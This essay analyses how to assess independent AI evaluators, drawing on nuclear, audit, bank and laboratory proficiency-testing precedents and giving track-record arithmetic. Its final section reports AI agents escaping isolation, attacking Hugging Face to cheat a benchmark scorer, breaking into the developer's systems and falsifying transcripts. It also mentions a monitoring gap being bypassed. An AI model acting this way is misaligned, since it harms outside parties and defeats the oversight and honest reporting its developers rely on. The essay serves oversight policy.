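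| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any process | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that the designers of the checks had never thought of | Several million dollars a year |

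They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 was very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. The embedded evaluations that began that autumn look in some respects like attempts at AAL-2 because they involve interviews and internal records, although Transluce's six weeks is short for that level.

The levels make blame fairer. If a developer hid a training run, an evaluator working at AAL-1 hasn't failed by missing it, but one at AAL-3 probably has. Some of the paper's sample conclusions are also easy to score. At AAL-2, an evaluator might state that it reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed the company followed its own release procedure, and a second team with the same access could check both claims. But the levels describe effort and access and come without error rates, so the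 claim that an AAL-2 evaluation finds more real flaws than an AAL-1 evaluation of the same developer is a reasonable assumption rather than a measured result.

Brundage and colleagues want the full report to go to the developer's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. The company could then publish a summary, along with the evaluator's attestation that it is fair. An arbitrator, or eventually a standards body, would settle disputes about redaction.

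The attestation addresses the worry that the developer has quietly softened the findings, but it is much less useful for judging the evaluator. An evaluator that missed a serious flaw can honestly attest that the summary matches its report, because the flaw appears in neither. Anyone who doubts the evaluator's honesty has the same reason to doubt its attestation.

To oversee the evaluators, the paper proposes an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body with government-approved standards that could inspect evaluations and revoke accreditation. It could, for example, have a different team repeat an evaluation with the same access. The paper also calls for funders to pay for public assessments of evaluators' quality, including how often evaluators reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, with reports on the state of the field at least every quarter. So even the leading plan for confidential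 evaluation would publish a good deal about the evaluators and keep mainly information about the developers confidential.

That is sensible, because none of the other candidates for scorekeeper can compare evaluators very well. A board sees only the evaluators its own company has let in, and it has an interest in how the company looks. OpenAI's board committee, which will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, is in this position. An insurer has a better motive, since it loses money if it trusts a bad evaluator, and it can compare clients. Brundage and colleagues hope premiums would also give the public a running measure of risk. But they report that some insurers have begun to exclude AI harms from their policies, and they think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing new models.

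### Nuclear plants: private ratings and shared danger

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They believed another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry, which is why the political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff borrowed from other operators. The team watches people work and reviews records, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the reports and ratings from the public, but it tells the industry's chief executives at private meetings how their plants compare, and it sends lessons from incidents to every operator. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the operators, requires INPO membership and considers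 the ratings when it sets premiums. A bad rating therefore costs an operator money and embarrasses its chief executive in front of peers.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the strength and the weakness of this arrangement. INPO had pressed the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, about poor management for years. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticisms to the company's board and enlisted other utilities' executives, and the company's leaders left. INPO had seen a real problem early, but people living near the plant had no way to know this, and private pressure achieved little until the public regulator stepped in.

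Emergency shutdowns at US reactors fell from several per plant each year in the early 1980s to less than one by the 2000s. INPO deserves some credit, but it is hard to say how much, because the government also tightened its rules and operators gained experience. INPO and the regulator also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over years while both were examining the plant.

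The operators, the insurer and government inspectors can read INPO's evaluation reports, and they learned mainly about the plants. The insurer could in principle also learn about INPO, since it knows the ratings and later receives the claims, but outsiders can't see whether it has compared the two. The public can follow a plant's condition through the inspection findings that the regulator publishes for each reactor, but can't compare those findings with INPO's ratings because the ratings are confidential. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld the regulator's refusal to release INPO's reports.

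Sharing was also easier for the nuclear industry because its companies competed less than AI developers do. In the 1980s most US utilities were regional monopolies, so one lost few customers by teaching another how to run a reactor. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. Given Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment, it looks very hard to set up a group in which developers read each other's evaluations. A disaster at one developer may well hurt the rest, but so far they seem to be more afraid of helping a rival.

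### Financial auditors: inspecting the inspectors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is the closest existing model for an auditor of auditors. Congress created it in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and the public learned how badly its auditor had failed. Unlike INPO, which judges the companies that run nuclear plants, the PCAOB judges the firms that check other companies' accounts. Those firms play the role that evaluators play in AI.

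The PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies every year, and smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors go through the working papers for some of a firm's audits, mostly ones that look risky and a few chosen at random. They check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. If the evidence fell seriously short, the audit counts as deficient and appears in Part I.A of the public report.

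The PCAOB's public report names the audit firm but conceals the client. It also omits criticisms of the firm's quality controls, which the PCAOB publishes only if the firm fails to fix them within 12 months. In March, the PCAOB (2026) released further portions of an earlier report because the firm had not dealt with certain problems to the board's satisfaction. The rule gives firms a strong reason to fix their controls. But because the public record leaves out the criticisms that firms addressed, a firm that quickly fixed many serious problems can look much like one that never had any.

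The combined deficiency rate at the "Big Four" (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC) has varied widely since 2020. It was 12 per cent in 2020 and 16 per cent in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). It then rose to 26 per cent in 2022 and 2023, and fell to 20 per cent in 2024. In the 2025 inspections it was 8 per cent, compared with 34 per cent at BDO and 33 per cent at Grant Thornton, the next two firms, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) describes failings in about half of the audits inspected at eight mid-sized firms.

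These numbers are not detection rates, because an auditor can collect too little evidence and still reach the right answer. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* states that only one of 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. The center represents the audit industry and has reason to stress this, but its point is sound. It adds that results from selected audits may not reflect a firm's work as a whole or allow fair comparisons between firms. Deficiencies still give some information about accuracy. In a 2019 paper, Daniel Aobdia, an accounting researcher with access to confidential inspection data, found that deficiencies were more likely in audits of companies that restated their accounts.

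Researchers have found reasonably good evidence that inspections improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors in foreign countries whose governments let PCAOB inspectors in with auditors in countries whose governments kept them out. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to earnings surprises after the inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

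The reports less clearly help outsiders tell good auditors from bad ones. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2010) compared them with the older system, in which audit firms reviewed each other and published an overall opinion. Clients had switched auditors in response to those opinions, but apparently did not in response to the PCAOB's reports. Lennox and Pittman concluded that outsiders knew less about audit firms' quality than before, partly because the PCAOB withholds its view of the firms' quality controls. A closed system can evidently improve examiners without showing the public which ones are good.

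### When nobody can check the scorekeeper

The latest PCAOB results are also hard to interpret. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, asks in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) whether the Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell to 8 per cent because audits improved or because inspections became softer. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37 per cent in 2023 to 28 per cent in 2024 and then to 5 per cent. With 64 audits in the sample, Kramer puts the probability that chance explains the last drop at 1 in 6,000. If the Big Four had stayed on their earlier trend, their combined rate would have been between 14 and 17 per cent.

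The calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show which of the others is right. Inspectors choose most audits by risk, so choosing differently would also change the rate. Politics might have affected it too. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and required it to shrink its staff. Firms see a draft of their report and can challenge its findings privately, first before the PCAOB's board and then before the commission. Kramer suspects that some findings were dropped after such challenges, but admits this is speculation. The law keeps the whole process confidential, so even if there is an innocent explanation, the two agencies may not be free to give it.

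Other evidence doesn't settle the matter. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) describes an October 2026 PCAOB staff report that found continued improvement across a broad range of firms, but the PCAOB is the organisation whose strictness is in question. Outside the United States, results have been getting worse. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes a survey by the international forum of audit regulators, in which the share of inspected audits with at least one finding has risen since 2022. The trends may differ because audit quality is diverging between countries or because inspectors' strictness is.

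The same doubt applies to the years when the rate went up. Erica Williams became the PCAOB's chair in January 2022, and the Big Four's rate rose by ten percentage points in that year's inspections. According to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*, 76 per cent of all the fines the PCAOB had ever imposed over audits came during her three and a half years. Perhaps audits got worse in 2022, or perhaps a tougher board found more of the problems that already existed. The current chair, Demetrios Logothetis, plans to overhaul the inspection programme (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*), which could make future rates still harder to compare with past ones.

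Leaks can also make scores unreliable. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after former PCAOB staff gave it confidential lists of the audits due for inspection and KPMG employees revised the files. A scorekeeper that chose AI evaluations to re-examine would have to keep its choices just as secret, and would probably recruit from the same small group of experts as the evaluators.

Outsiders can therefore learn something about audit firms from the PCAOB if they trust it, but they can check very little about the PCAOB itself. According to Kramer, clients' audit committees may ask their auditor what changed between the draft report and the final one, and Congress can probably demand the records. An AI version of the PCAOB would need a similar check from the start, such as a second body that re-examines a random sample of its decisions.

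### Banks: secret ratings and public failures

Under the CAMELS system, US bank examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and give it an overall rating. Regulators forbid banks to disclose these ratings because they fear that news of a bad one could start a run and make the bank fail, and because they want bankers to speak openly with examiners.

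When a bank's failure causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund, much of the secrecy ends. Federal law requires the inspector general of the responsible regulator to investigate. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve published its own review, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. It also released ratings and letters that would normally have stayed private.

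Barr's review strongly criticized the examiners. From 2017 to 2021, they judged the parent company's management satisfactory even though they repeatedly noted weak risk management. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. Examiners had identified problems with how it managed the risk of rising interest rates, and that risk contributed to the failure, but they had not yet lowered the relevant rating.

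The review showed that the examiners had underestimated some of the bank's weaknesses, and had identified others but failed to force the bank to fix them. Nobody could have told these two kinds of failure apart from the bank's collapse alone. To learn as much about an AI evaluator, an investigator would need its private drafts and its correspondence with the developer, as well as the final report.

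However, failures are a skewed sample. Reviews of failed banks reveal the warnings that examiners missed or didn't press, but not the false alarms, such as a sound bank that spent years under restrictions because an examiner was too harsh. If AI investigations followed only disasters, evaluators would learn that missing a flaw could ruin them and that raising false alarms was fairly safe.

Studies by researchers with access to confidential bank ratings are the best evidence that confidential verdicts can produce lasting knowledge. Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther (1998) matched these ratings with later bank failures. They found that once a rating was more than about two quarters old, a statistical model using the banks' published accounts usually predicted failure more accurately. *Inconsistent Regulators*, by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014), compared the examiners. Federal and state agencies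 take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so both see the same banks. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. Banks also failed more often in states whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts, which suggests that the federal examiners weren't simply being harsh.

Outsiders got these results without seeing any individual bank's rating. Other researchers can repeat the analysis, but only if they have access to the confidential data. This kind of study is a better model for AI than Barr's review because it doesn't require a disaster and it covers cases where the examiners were right.

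### What AI evaluation lacks

The comparison of federal and state examiners depended on conditions that AI evaluations mostly lack. Two agencies examined the same banks, on a schedule the banks didn't choose, using the same scale. AI developers choose their evaluators and usually give each one a different question. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that without technical standards for testing, evaluators design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. It leaves common methods and the accreditation of evaluators to future work.

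The banking researchers also had many clear outcomes to match with the ratings. A bank fails on a particular day, and a company that restates its accounts has to announce it. Few AI evaluations have had comparably clear outcomes so far, and nobody is obliged to investigate the evaluator's part when a model causes harm. Verdicts on AI systems are also harder to match with outcomes because they can expire quickly. A bank's rating may go stale in two quarters, but Brundage and colleagues warn that a verdict on an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the system.

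Above all, the existing scorekeepers can insist on seeing the evidence. Bank examiners and the PCAOB have legal powers, and INPO is backed by an insurer that can refuse cover. No body has comparable power to obtain AI evaluators' findings. The House of Commons committee offered to read METR's full report on Anthropic in confidence, as supporters of trusted bodies would recommend, but it did so only after Anthropic had declined to supply the text.

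## The case for testing the evaluators themselves

Publishing findings usually requires the developer's consent, and a trusted body needs either that consent or the legal power to act without it. Testing evaluators on cases made for the purpose requires neither. For example, an organiser could take a model whose weights anyone can download, make twenty copies and train a hidden defect into twelve of them. Each evaluator would receive all twenty without knowing how many were defective, and would state which ones it thought were defective and how sure it was. The organiser could then calculate and publish each evaluator's detection rate, false-alarm rate and calibration without releasing any client's results.

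Such a test provides much of what the other approaches struggle to get. The organiser knows the ground truth from the start, so nobody has to wait for a disaster to learn which evaluators were right. All the evaluators answer the same question about the same systems, and no developer can withhold embarrassing cases. The eight sound copies reveal false alarms, which investigations of disasters miss. A new evaluator could also build a record before any developer agreed to give it access.

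The test would not show whether an evaluator reports what it finds in real work, because a test involves no client to upset.

### How medical laboratories prove their accuracy

Medical laboratories also have to keep results private, and patients can rarely tell whether a result was wrong. The United States therefore uses proficiency testing, which sends many laboratories the same known samples, belonging to no patient, and scores their answers. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments in October 1988 to ensure accurate testing of human specimens. According to the Federal Register's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022), rules issued in 1992 required every laboratory doing moderately or highly complex tests to enrol in an approved proficiency testing scheme.

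The law combines proficiency testing with accreditation, in which a recognised body confirms that an organisation meets set standards. Under the U.S. Code's *Certification of laboratories*, a laboratory needs a government certificate, valid for at most two years, before it may accept human specimens. It can qualify through a private non-profit accreditation body whose standards are at least as strict as the government's. Those standards cover staff qualifications, equipment, record-keeping and quality control. The government also evaluates each accreditation body every year, partly by inspecting enough of its laboratories to estimate its performance. A laboratory with qualified staff and good records could still get wrong answers, so it must also pass proficiency tests.

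The federal rules in eCFR's *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty* require a bacteriology scheme to send at least five samples per round and hold at least three rounds a year. At least a quarter of the samples must mix the main organism with bacteria that normally live in the body. In parasitology, some samples must contain no parasites. The organiser accepts an answer as correct if at least 80 per cent of ten or more referee laboratories, or at least 80 per cent of all participants, agree on it.

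The scoring penalises false alarms. For each sample, the organiser divides the number of organisms the laboratory identified correctly by the number present plus the number it reported wrongly. If a sample contains one organism and the laboratory correctly reports it but also reports one that isn't there, the laboratory scores 1 / (1 + 1), or 50 per cent.

Laboratories must score at least 80 per cent in each round of proficiency testing for most kinds of test, and 100 per cent for blood typing, according to eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty*. A laboratory that skips a round without an accepted reason scores zero. A laboratory that fails one round must undertake retraining. Failing two rounds in a row, or two out of three, counts as "unsuccessful performance" and can lead to sanctions. After the first unsuccessful performance, the laboratory must submit a plan to correct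 the problem and pass the next round, according to *Mandatory Citations* from ACHC, an accreditation body. After the second, it must stop doing that test for six months and pass two consecutive rounds before it can resume.

Anyone may ask for a laboratory's proficiency results, and the government must include any explanation needed to interpret them. The public can therefore learn how accurate a laboratory is without seeing any patient's results. Advocates of testing AI evaluators want roughly the same arrangement.

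Reading Pap smears, which are slides of cells that may show signs of cervical cancer, is closer to AI evaluation because it depends heavily on judgement. The rules require testing for individuals as well as laboratories. Each reader takes an annual test of ten slides, with a limit of two hours, and needs 90 per cent to pass. Someone who fails three successive tests must stop reading slides, complete at least 35 hours of further education and pass a 20-slide test before starting again. Testing individuals might make sense for AI evaluators too. Their teams are small (METR sent six people to Anthropic), so an organisation's good score could depend on two or three researchers who later leave.

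Laboratories have an incentive to take special care over the test samples, or to cheat. The rule on enrolment, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires them to use their usual staff and methods and to test each sample only as many times as they would a patient's. They may not discuss results with other laboratories before the deadline, and one that deliberately sends a sample elsewhere for analysis can lose its certification for at least a year. Because it is hard to check that staff took no extra care, the scores probably reflect a laboratory's best work better than its routine work. An AI evaluator whose accreditation was at stake could likewise assign its best people to the test. Limiting the time, as the Pap smear rules do, would help a little.

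### Scoring a measurement

A sample either contains a bacterium or doesn't, but many laboratory tests produce a number. International schemes often score these with a z-score:

*z* = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / allowed spread

The assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the right answer, and the allowed spread is a standard deviation that the organiser chooses for the scheme. Suppose a water sample has an assigned value of 10 micrograms of lead per litre and an allowed spread of 0.8. A laboratory that reports 12 gets a z-score of (12 − 10) / 0.8, or 2.5. *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet from the European analytical chemistry network Eurachem, classifies scores between −2 and 2 as acceptable, scores of 3 or more in either direction as unacceptable, and anything in between, including this laboratory's 2.5, as a warning.

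The z-score would suit AI evaluations that estimate a rate, such as how often a model complies with a certain kind of malicious request. The organiser could run the test many thousands of times to set the assigned value, then see how close each evaluator came to it with a normal budget.

The organiser can also derive the assigned value from the participants' own results, but this is riskier in AI. If most evaluators used the same flawed method, they would get excellent z-scores for the same wrong answer, while an evaluator with a better method would fail. Brundage and colleagues' proposal to measure how often evaluators reach similar conclusions from the same evidence shares this weakness. Agreement is useful information, but an organiser who planted the flaw already knows the right answer and doesn't need to infer it from agreement.

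### What the AI proposals would check

Governments and companies increasingly want outside evaluation but haven't settled who is fit to do it. Under an accord that the White House released on 29 September 2026, AI developers are to have outside auditors or evaluators assess their safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would presumably benefit from stricter entry rules, but the gap is real. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality review, none of which requires an evaluator to show that it gets right answers.

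The day before the accord, the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, proposed a more ambitious system. Its *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, calls for a federal body that would accredit evaluators, oversee them and assign them to evaluations. Developers could opt in, and their fees would fund the system. Garcia and Singh object that safety claims about AI currently rest on tests by developers or by vendors the developers choose.

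Neutral assignment would make an evaluator less dependent on pleasing the developer, because the developer could no longer pick a more lenient one next time. A reform of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat that included random assignment made auditors' reports more truthful. Assignment would also make evaluators' records easier to compare. If developers with something to hide choose lenient evaluators, a low rate of critical findings could reflect either the evaluator or its clients. Random assignment by the clearinghouse would tend to even out the differences between clients over enough cases.

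But assignment doesn't measure performance, and it is unclear whether the clearinghouse's accreditation would. Garcia and Singh want "clear minimum benchmarks and standards" for evaluators, which could mean a scored test on known cases or just a list of required qualifications and procedures. The clearinghouse would be well placed to organise proficiency tests, because it would have funding and could refuse work to evaluators that failed.

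The European Union is already designing a way to score evaluators. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate those models, and a code of practice sets out when outside evaluators should take part. In July 2026 the EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, presented draft requirements for outside evaluators to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, describes plans to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should have expertise in the relevant risk, know how to run evaluations, and be free of managerial, financial or operational influence from the developer. The AI Office says its views may change as the field develops.

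These scores would measure credentials. They could show that a developer partly owned an evaluator, but two independent evaluators with well-qualified staff would both score well even if one missed twice as many flaws as the other. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*, reported on an earlier exercise that came closer to examining actual work, in which members of an EU network reviewed third-party evaluations at a workshop. Peer reviewers can spot a badly designed test, but they can't tell whether the evaluator missed a flaw in the model unless they know about the flaw themselves.

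*Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, deals with procedure. The network, which links government institutes from nine countries and the EU, completed it in July 2026 for outside evaluators who run automated tests. The network advises them to define what they are measuring, keep the questions used to adjust a test separate from those used for the final score, check automated graders against human judgement, and keep full logs. Following this advice would help evaluators make fewer mistakes and make their work easier to compare, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives as one of its aims.

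One step in the guidance, a little like a proficiency test, is for evaluators to check that their early results roughly match the developer's scores or other published ones, and to investigate any large difference. This is meant to catch technical faults, such as a badly configured copy of the model. It would be a poor measure of the evaluator, because an evaluator that always agreed with the developer would look perfect. The guidance also leaves out the interpretation of results and tests of safeguards, AI agents and models' propensities (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way). These are most of the areas METR and Apollo Research work in. The network plans to turn to agents next.

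The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has the means to run blind tests, but uses them to test models rather than evaluators. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes standardised evaluations of AI models on data that the developers haven't seen. The organiser of a proficiency test would need to keep similar information from the evaluators.

### Risks without a right answer

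Critics can fairly object that, for many of the most important risks, AI has no equivalent of a vial containing a known bacterium. Nobody has a verified example of a model that would help bring about a catastrophe if it got the chance, so nobody can include one in a test. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, a 2024 report from a US government agency, describes one commenter's view that AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions, at least if auditors could be liable for false assurance. Such questions are easy to score, but how likely a model is to deceive its developer next year can't be answered with a yes or no.

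Testing only what is easy to score could also do harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could easily overlook the most consequential risks. If accreditation depended on scored tests, evaluators would have reason to hire and train for the tests and to neglect risks the tests left out.

Laboratory regulation has a sensible way to handle skills that are hard to test. The law requires a proficiency test for each examination a laboratory is certified to do, except where such a test "cannot reasonably be developed". Laboratories must then establish their accuracy in another way. Certificates also apply to particular categories of test, so a laboratory certified for bacteriology can't use its good scores there to qualify for blood typing. Similarly, an AI evaluator could have a published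 score for finding gaps in monitoring software and none for predicting whether models will scheme. Readers would then know which of its verdicts relied on a tested skill, which they couldn't learn from a general "accredited evaluator" badge.

Testing could begin with tasks that evaluators already do. An organiser could leave known gaps in a monitoring system, or write a safety case with a serious error, and see who finds them. It could also hand out transcripts in which it knows which runs involved reward hacking, much as Pap smear readers are tested on slides with known diagnoses. These tasks cover a fair part of the work in METR's and Transluce's assessments.

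Embedded evaluation would be harder to test. Much of the skill is knowing which documents to ask for and noticing when an employee's answer doesn't fit the records. An organiser could build a fictional company with fake files and actors for staff, but this would be expensive, and real developers may be evasive in ways actors aren't.

AI tests would also need replacing more often than laboratory samples. Laboratories can be tested with the same species of bacterium for decades, but a planted defect that is hard to find this year may be easy next year, once evaluators have better tools or the details have leaked. The organiser would need people about as skilled as the evaluators, and the field has few of them. The referee method would also take up much of the field, since ten referees would be more than half of the 19 organisations at the EU's workshop. These are good reasons to start small,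 with tests in which the organiser plants the answer itself, but not to wait until every risk has a test.

### Four questions that divide the three cases

The choice between publication, trusted bodies and purpose-made tests depends largely on four questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. **Can track records accumulate at all?** Publication and trusted bodies both need enough real verdicts with known outcomes to separate good evaluators from bad ones. If there are too few, purpose-made cases may be the only way to get the numbers.
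2. **Does publicity discipline evaluators?** Advocates of publication expect evaluators to be more careful and candid when outsiders can see their mistakes. If evaluators do equally good work for private readers, confidentiality costs less than they fear.
3. **Does re-testing expose poor work?** A trusted body could have a second team repeat an evaluation without knowing the first result. This helps only if the second team catches what the first one missed or left out.
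4. **Do planted flaws stand for real ones?** If evaluators who find planted flaws are no better than others at finding real ones, a proficiency test would reward the wrong skill.

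## How many cases a track record needs

Whether track records can accumulate depends partly on how many cases they need. Suppose every evaluator is either good, finding 90 per cent of real flaws, or poor, finding 60 per cent. An observer who doesn't know which kind a particular evaluator is starts with even odds. Each time a system turns out to have had a flaw, the observer checks whether the evaluator found it and adjusts the odds.

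### Counting finds and misses

If a good evaluator finds 90 per cent of flaws and a poor one finds 60 per cent, each flaw found multiplies the odds that the evaluator is good by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. Each flaw missed multiplies those odds by 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25, so one miss cancels out more than three finds.

The average speed of learning is easier to work out with logarithms, because odds multiply but their logarithms add. If the evaluator is in fact good, each flawed case raises the natural logarithm of the odds by an average of

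0.9 × ln 1.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.25 ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 ≈ 0.23

Confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 19 is about 2.94. Reaching that level takes about 2.94 / 0.23, or 13, flawed cases. The observer would recognise a poor evaluator sooner, after nine or ten cases, because poor evaluators miss more often and misses are more informative.

Luck matters a lot with so few cases. After 13 flawed cases, a good evaluator has only a 62 per cent chance of having reached the 95 per cent mark, because two misses would leave the odds at about 5 to 1. It takes 25 cases to raise that chance to 90 per cent.

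Most evaluations don't involve a flaw that someone later confirms. If one in ten does, collecting 13 flawed cases takes about 130 evaluations. An evaluator that completed 20 thorough evaluations a year would need six and a half years.

The number of cases needed also grows quickly as the two kinds of evaluator get closer in detection rate. Distinguishing a detection rate of 90 per cent from one of 80 per cent takes about 80 flawed cases, or 800 evaluations if one in ten cases is flawed. A record of real cases might therefore be enough to identify a bad evaluator within a decade, but there is little chance it would be enough to rank the good ones.

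### What sharing between developers changes

If five developers each commissioned 26 of the 130 evaluations and told each other nothing, each would have two or three informative cases. The table shows how this could look for an evaluator that found 12 flaws and missed one.

| Developer | Finds | Misses | Odds that the evaluator is good | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
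| B | 2 | 0 | 2.3 to 1 | 69% |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.56 to 1 | 36% |
| D | 3 | 0 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| E | 2 | 0 | 2.3 to 1 | 69% |
| All five together | 12 | 1 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

Developer C would probably drop the evaluator, and none of the others could be confident in it, although their combined evidence is strong. Without sharing, each developer would need 130 evaluations of its own, or 650 in total, to learn what they could all have learned from 130 shared ones.

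Each developer would need to share only two numbers, which reveal no technical details. But a developer that reports three finds also admits to three flaws, so it might agree to tell a trusted body but not its competitors. All five developers would also have to count flaws the same way and report every case, since selective release would distort a shared tally just as it distorts a published one.

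Pooling also means assuming that the evaluator is equally good everywhere. If Developer C gave the evaluator a week of access and the others gave it two months, the miss may be due more to C's terms than to the evaluator's ability. The tally should therefore record what access the evaluator had in each case, as well as the result.

### Adding false alarms

The calculation so far leaves out false alarms. Suppose that a good evaluator raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of sound systems and a poor one on 20 per cent. Each false alarm then multiplies the odds that the evaluator is good by 0.05 / 0.2, or 0.25, and each correct clean verdict multiplies them by 0.95 / 0.8, or about 1.19. An evaluator that raised the alarm on one flawed system and nine sound ones would have odds of less than one in 100,000.

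Each clean verdict is only weak evidence, but there are many of them. If the other nine evaluations in every ten concerned sound systems, and someone confirmed this, an observer would need about 28 evaluations instead of 130. Checking one of the nine would reduce the number to about 92. Following up a random sample of clean verdicts could therefore save years, even if most of the checks found no problems.

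### Why the truth is hard to establish

All these figures hold only if the observer eventually learns which systems had flaws. Publishing every report in full would not guarantee this, partly because a useful warning can prevent the event that would have proved it right.

Suppose a good evaluator finds nine of a developer's ten flaws, and the developer repairs seven of them in time. The other three cause incidents, and the evaluator had warned about two of them. Its public record is therefore two out of three, barely better than the poor evaluator's 60 per cent. If the developer had ignored every warning, the record would have been nine out of ten. Repairing flaws after a warning therefore makes the evaluator's record look worse, unless the developer confirms each flaw before repairing it and publicly reports that it did.

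Some findings need no later event to confirm them. When METR's researcher got past Anthropic's monitoring software, that proved the software had a gap. A warning that a model may one day deceive its developer can't be confirmed this way.

Nobody has much reason to pay for a second evaluation of a model that passed the first and seems to work. If an evaluator passes a flawed model and nothing goes wrong before the developer replaces it, the evaluator's track record won't include the mistake.

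Old cases also lose value. Models change within months, evaluators adopt new methods and researchers move between organisations, so a verdict from three years ago may be about other people using other tools on a much weaker model. Suppose the observer halves the weight of each case every year. An evaluator with two flawed cases a year would then never have the equivalent of more than four recent ones (2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on), and the observer's confidence in a good evaluator would level off at about 71 per cent. Waiting longer would not help, because the evaluator would need more than six confirmed flaws every year, or about 65 evaluations.

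Finally, one incident can affect several evaluators' records at once. If three evaluators passed the same model and it later caused harm, all three records would worsen equally, so an observer couldn't use the incident to tell which evaluator was best. If all three had used the same test, their failures might amount to one mistake counted three times.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much work it takes to establish the facts of even one case. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Many had tasks with no legitimate solution. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly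 at learning how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could cheat it.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the break-in to 11–13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and told the public on 21 July.

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, and could redact any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the work. The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, earlier incidents in training, and OpenAI's repairs were all out of scope. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

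The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts, far more than they could read. They gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models METR identified in the attack. METR acknowledged that these agents made errors it did not catch for some time, often adopted the perspective of the agents they were reviewing, and could have lied without METR noticing. The attackers had also falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. METR found only small, obvious examples, but could not rule out better-hidden ones.

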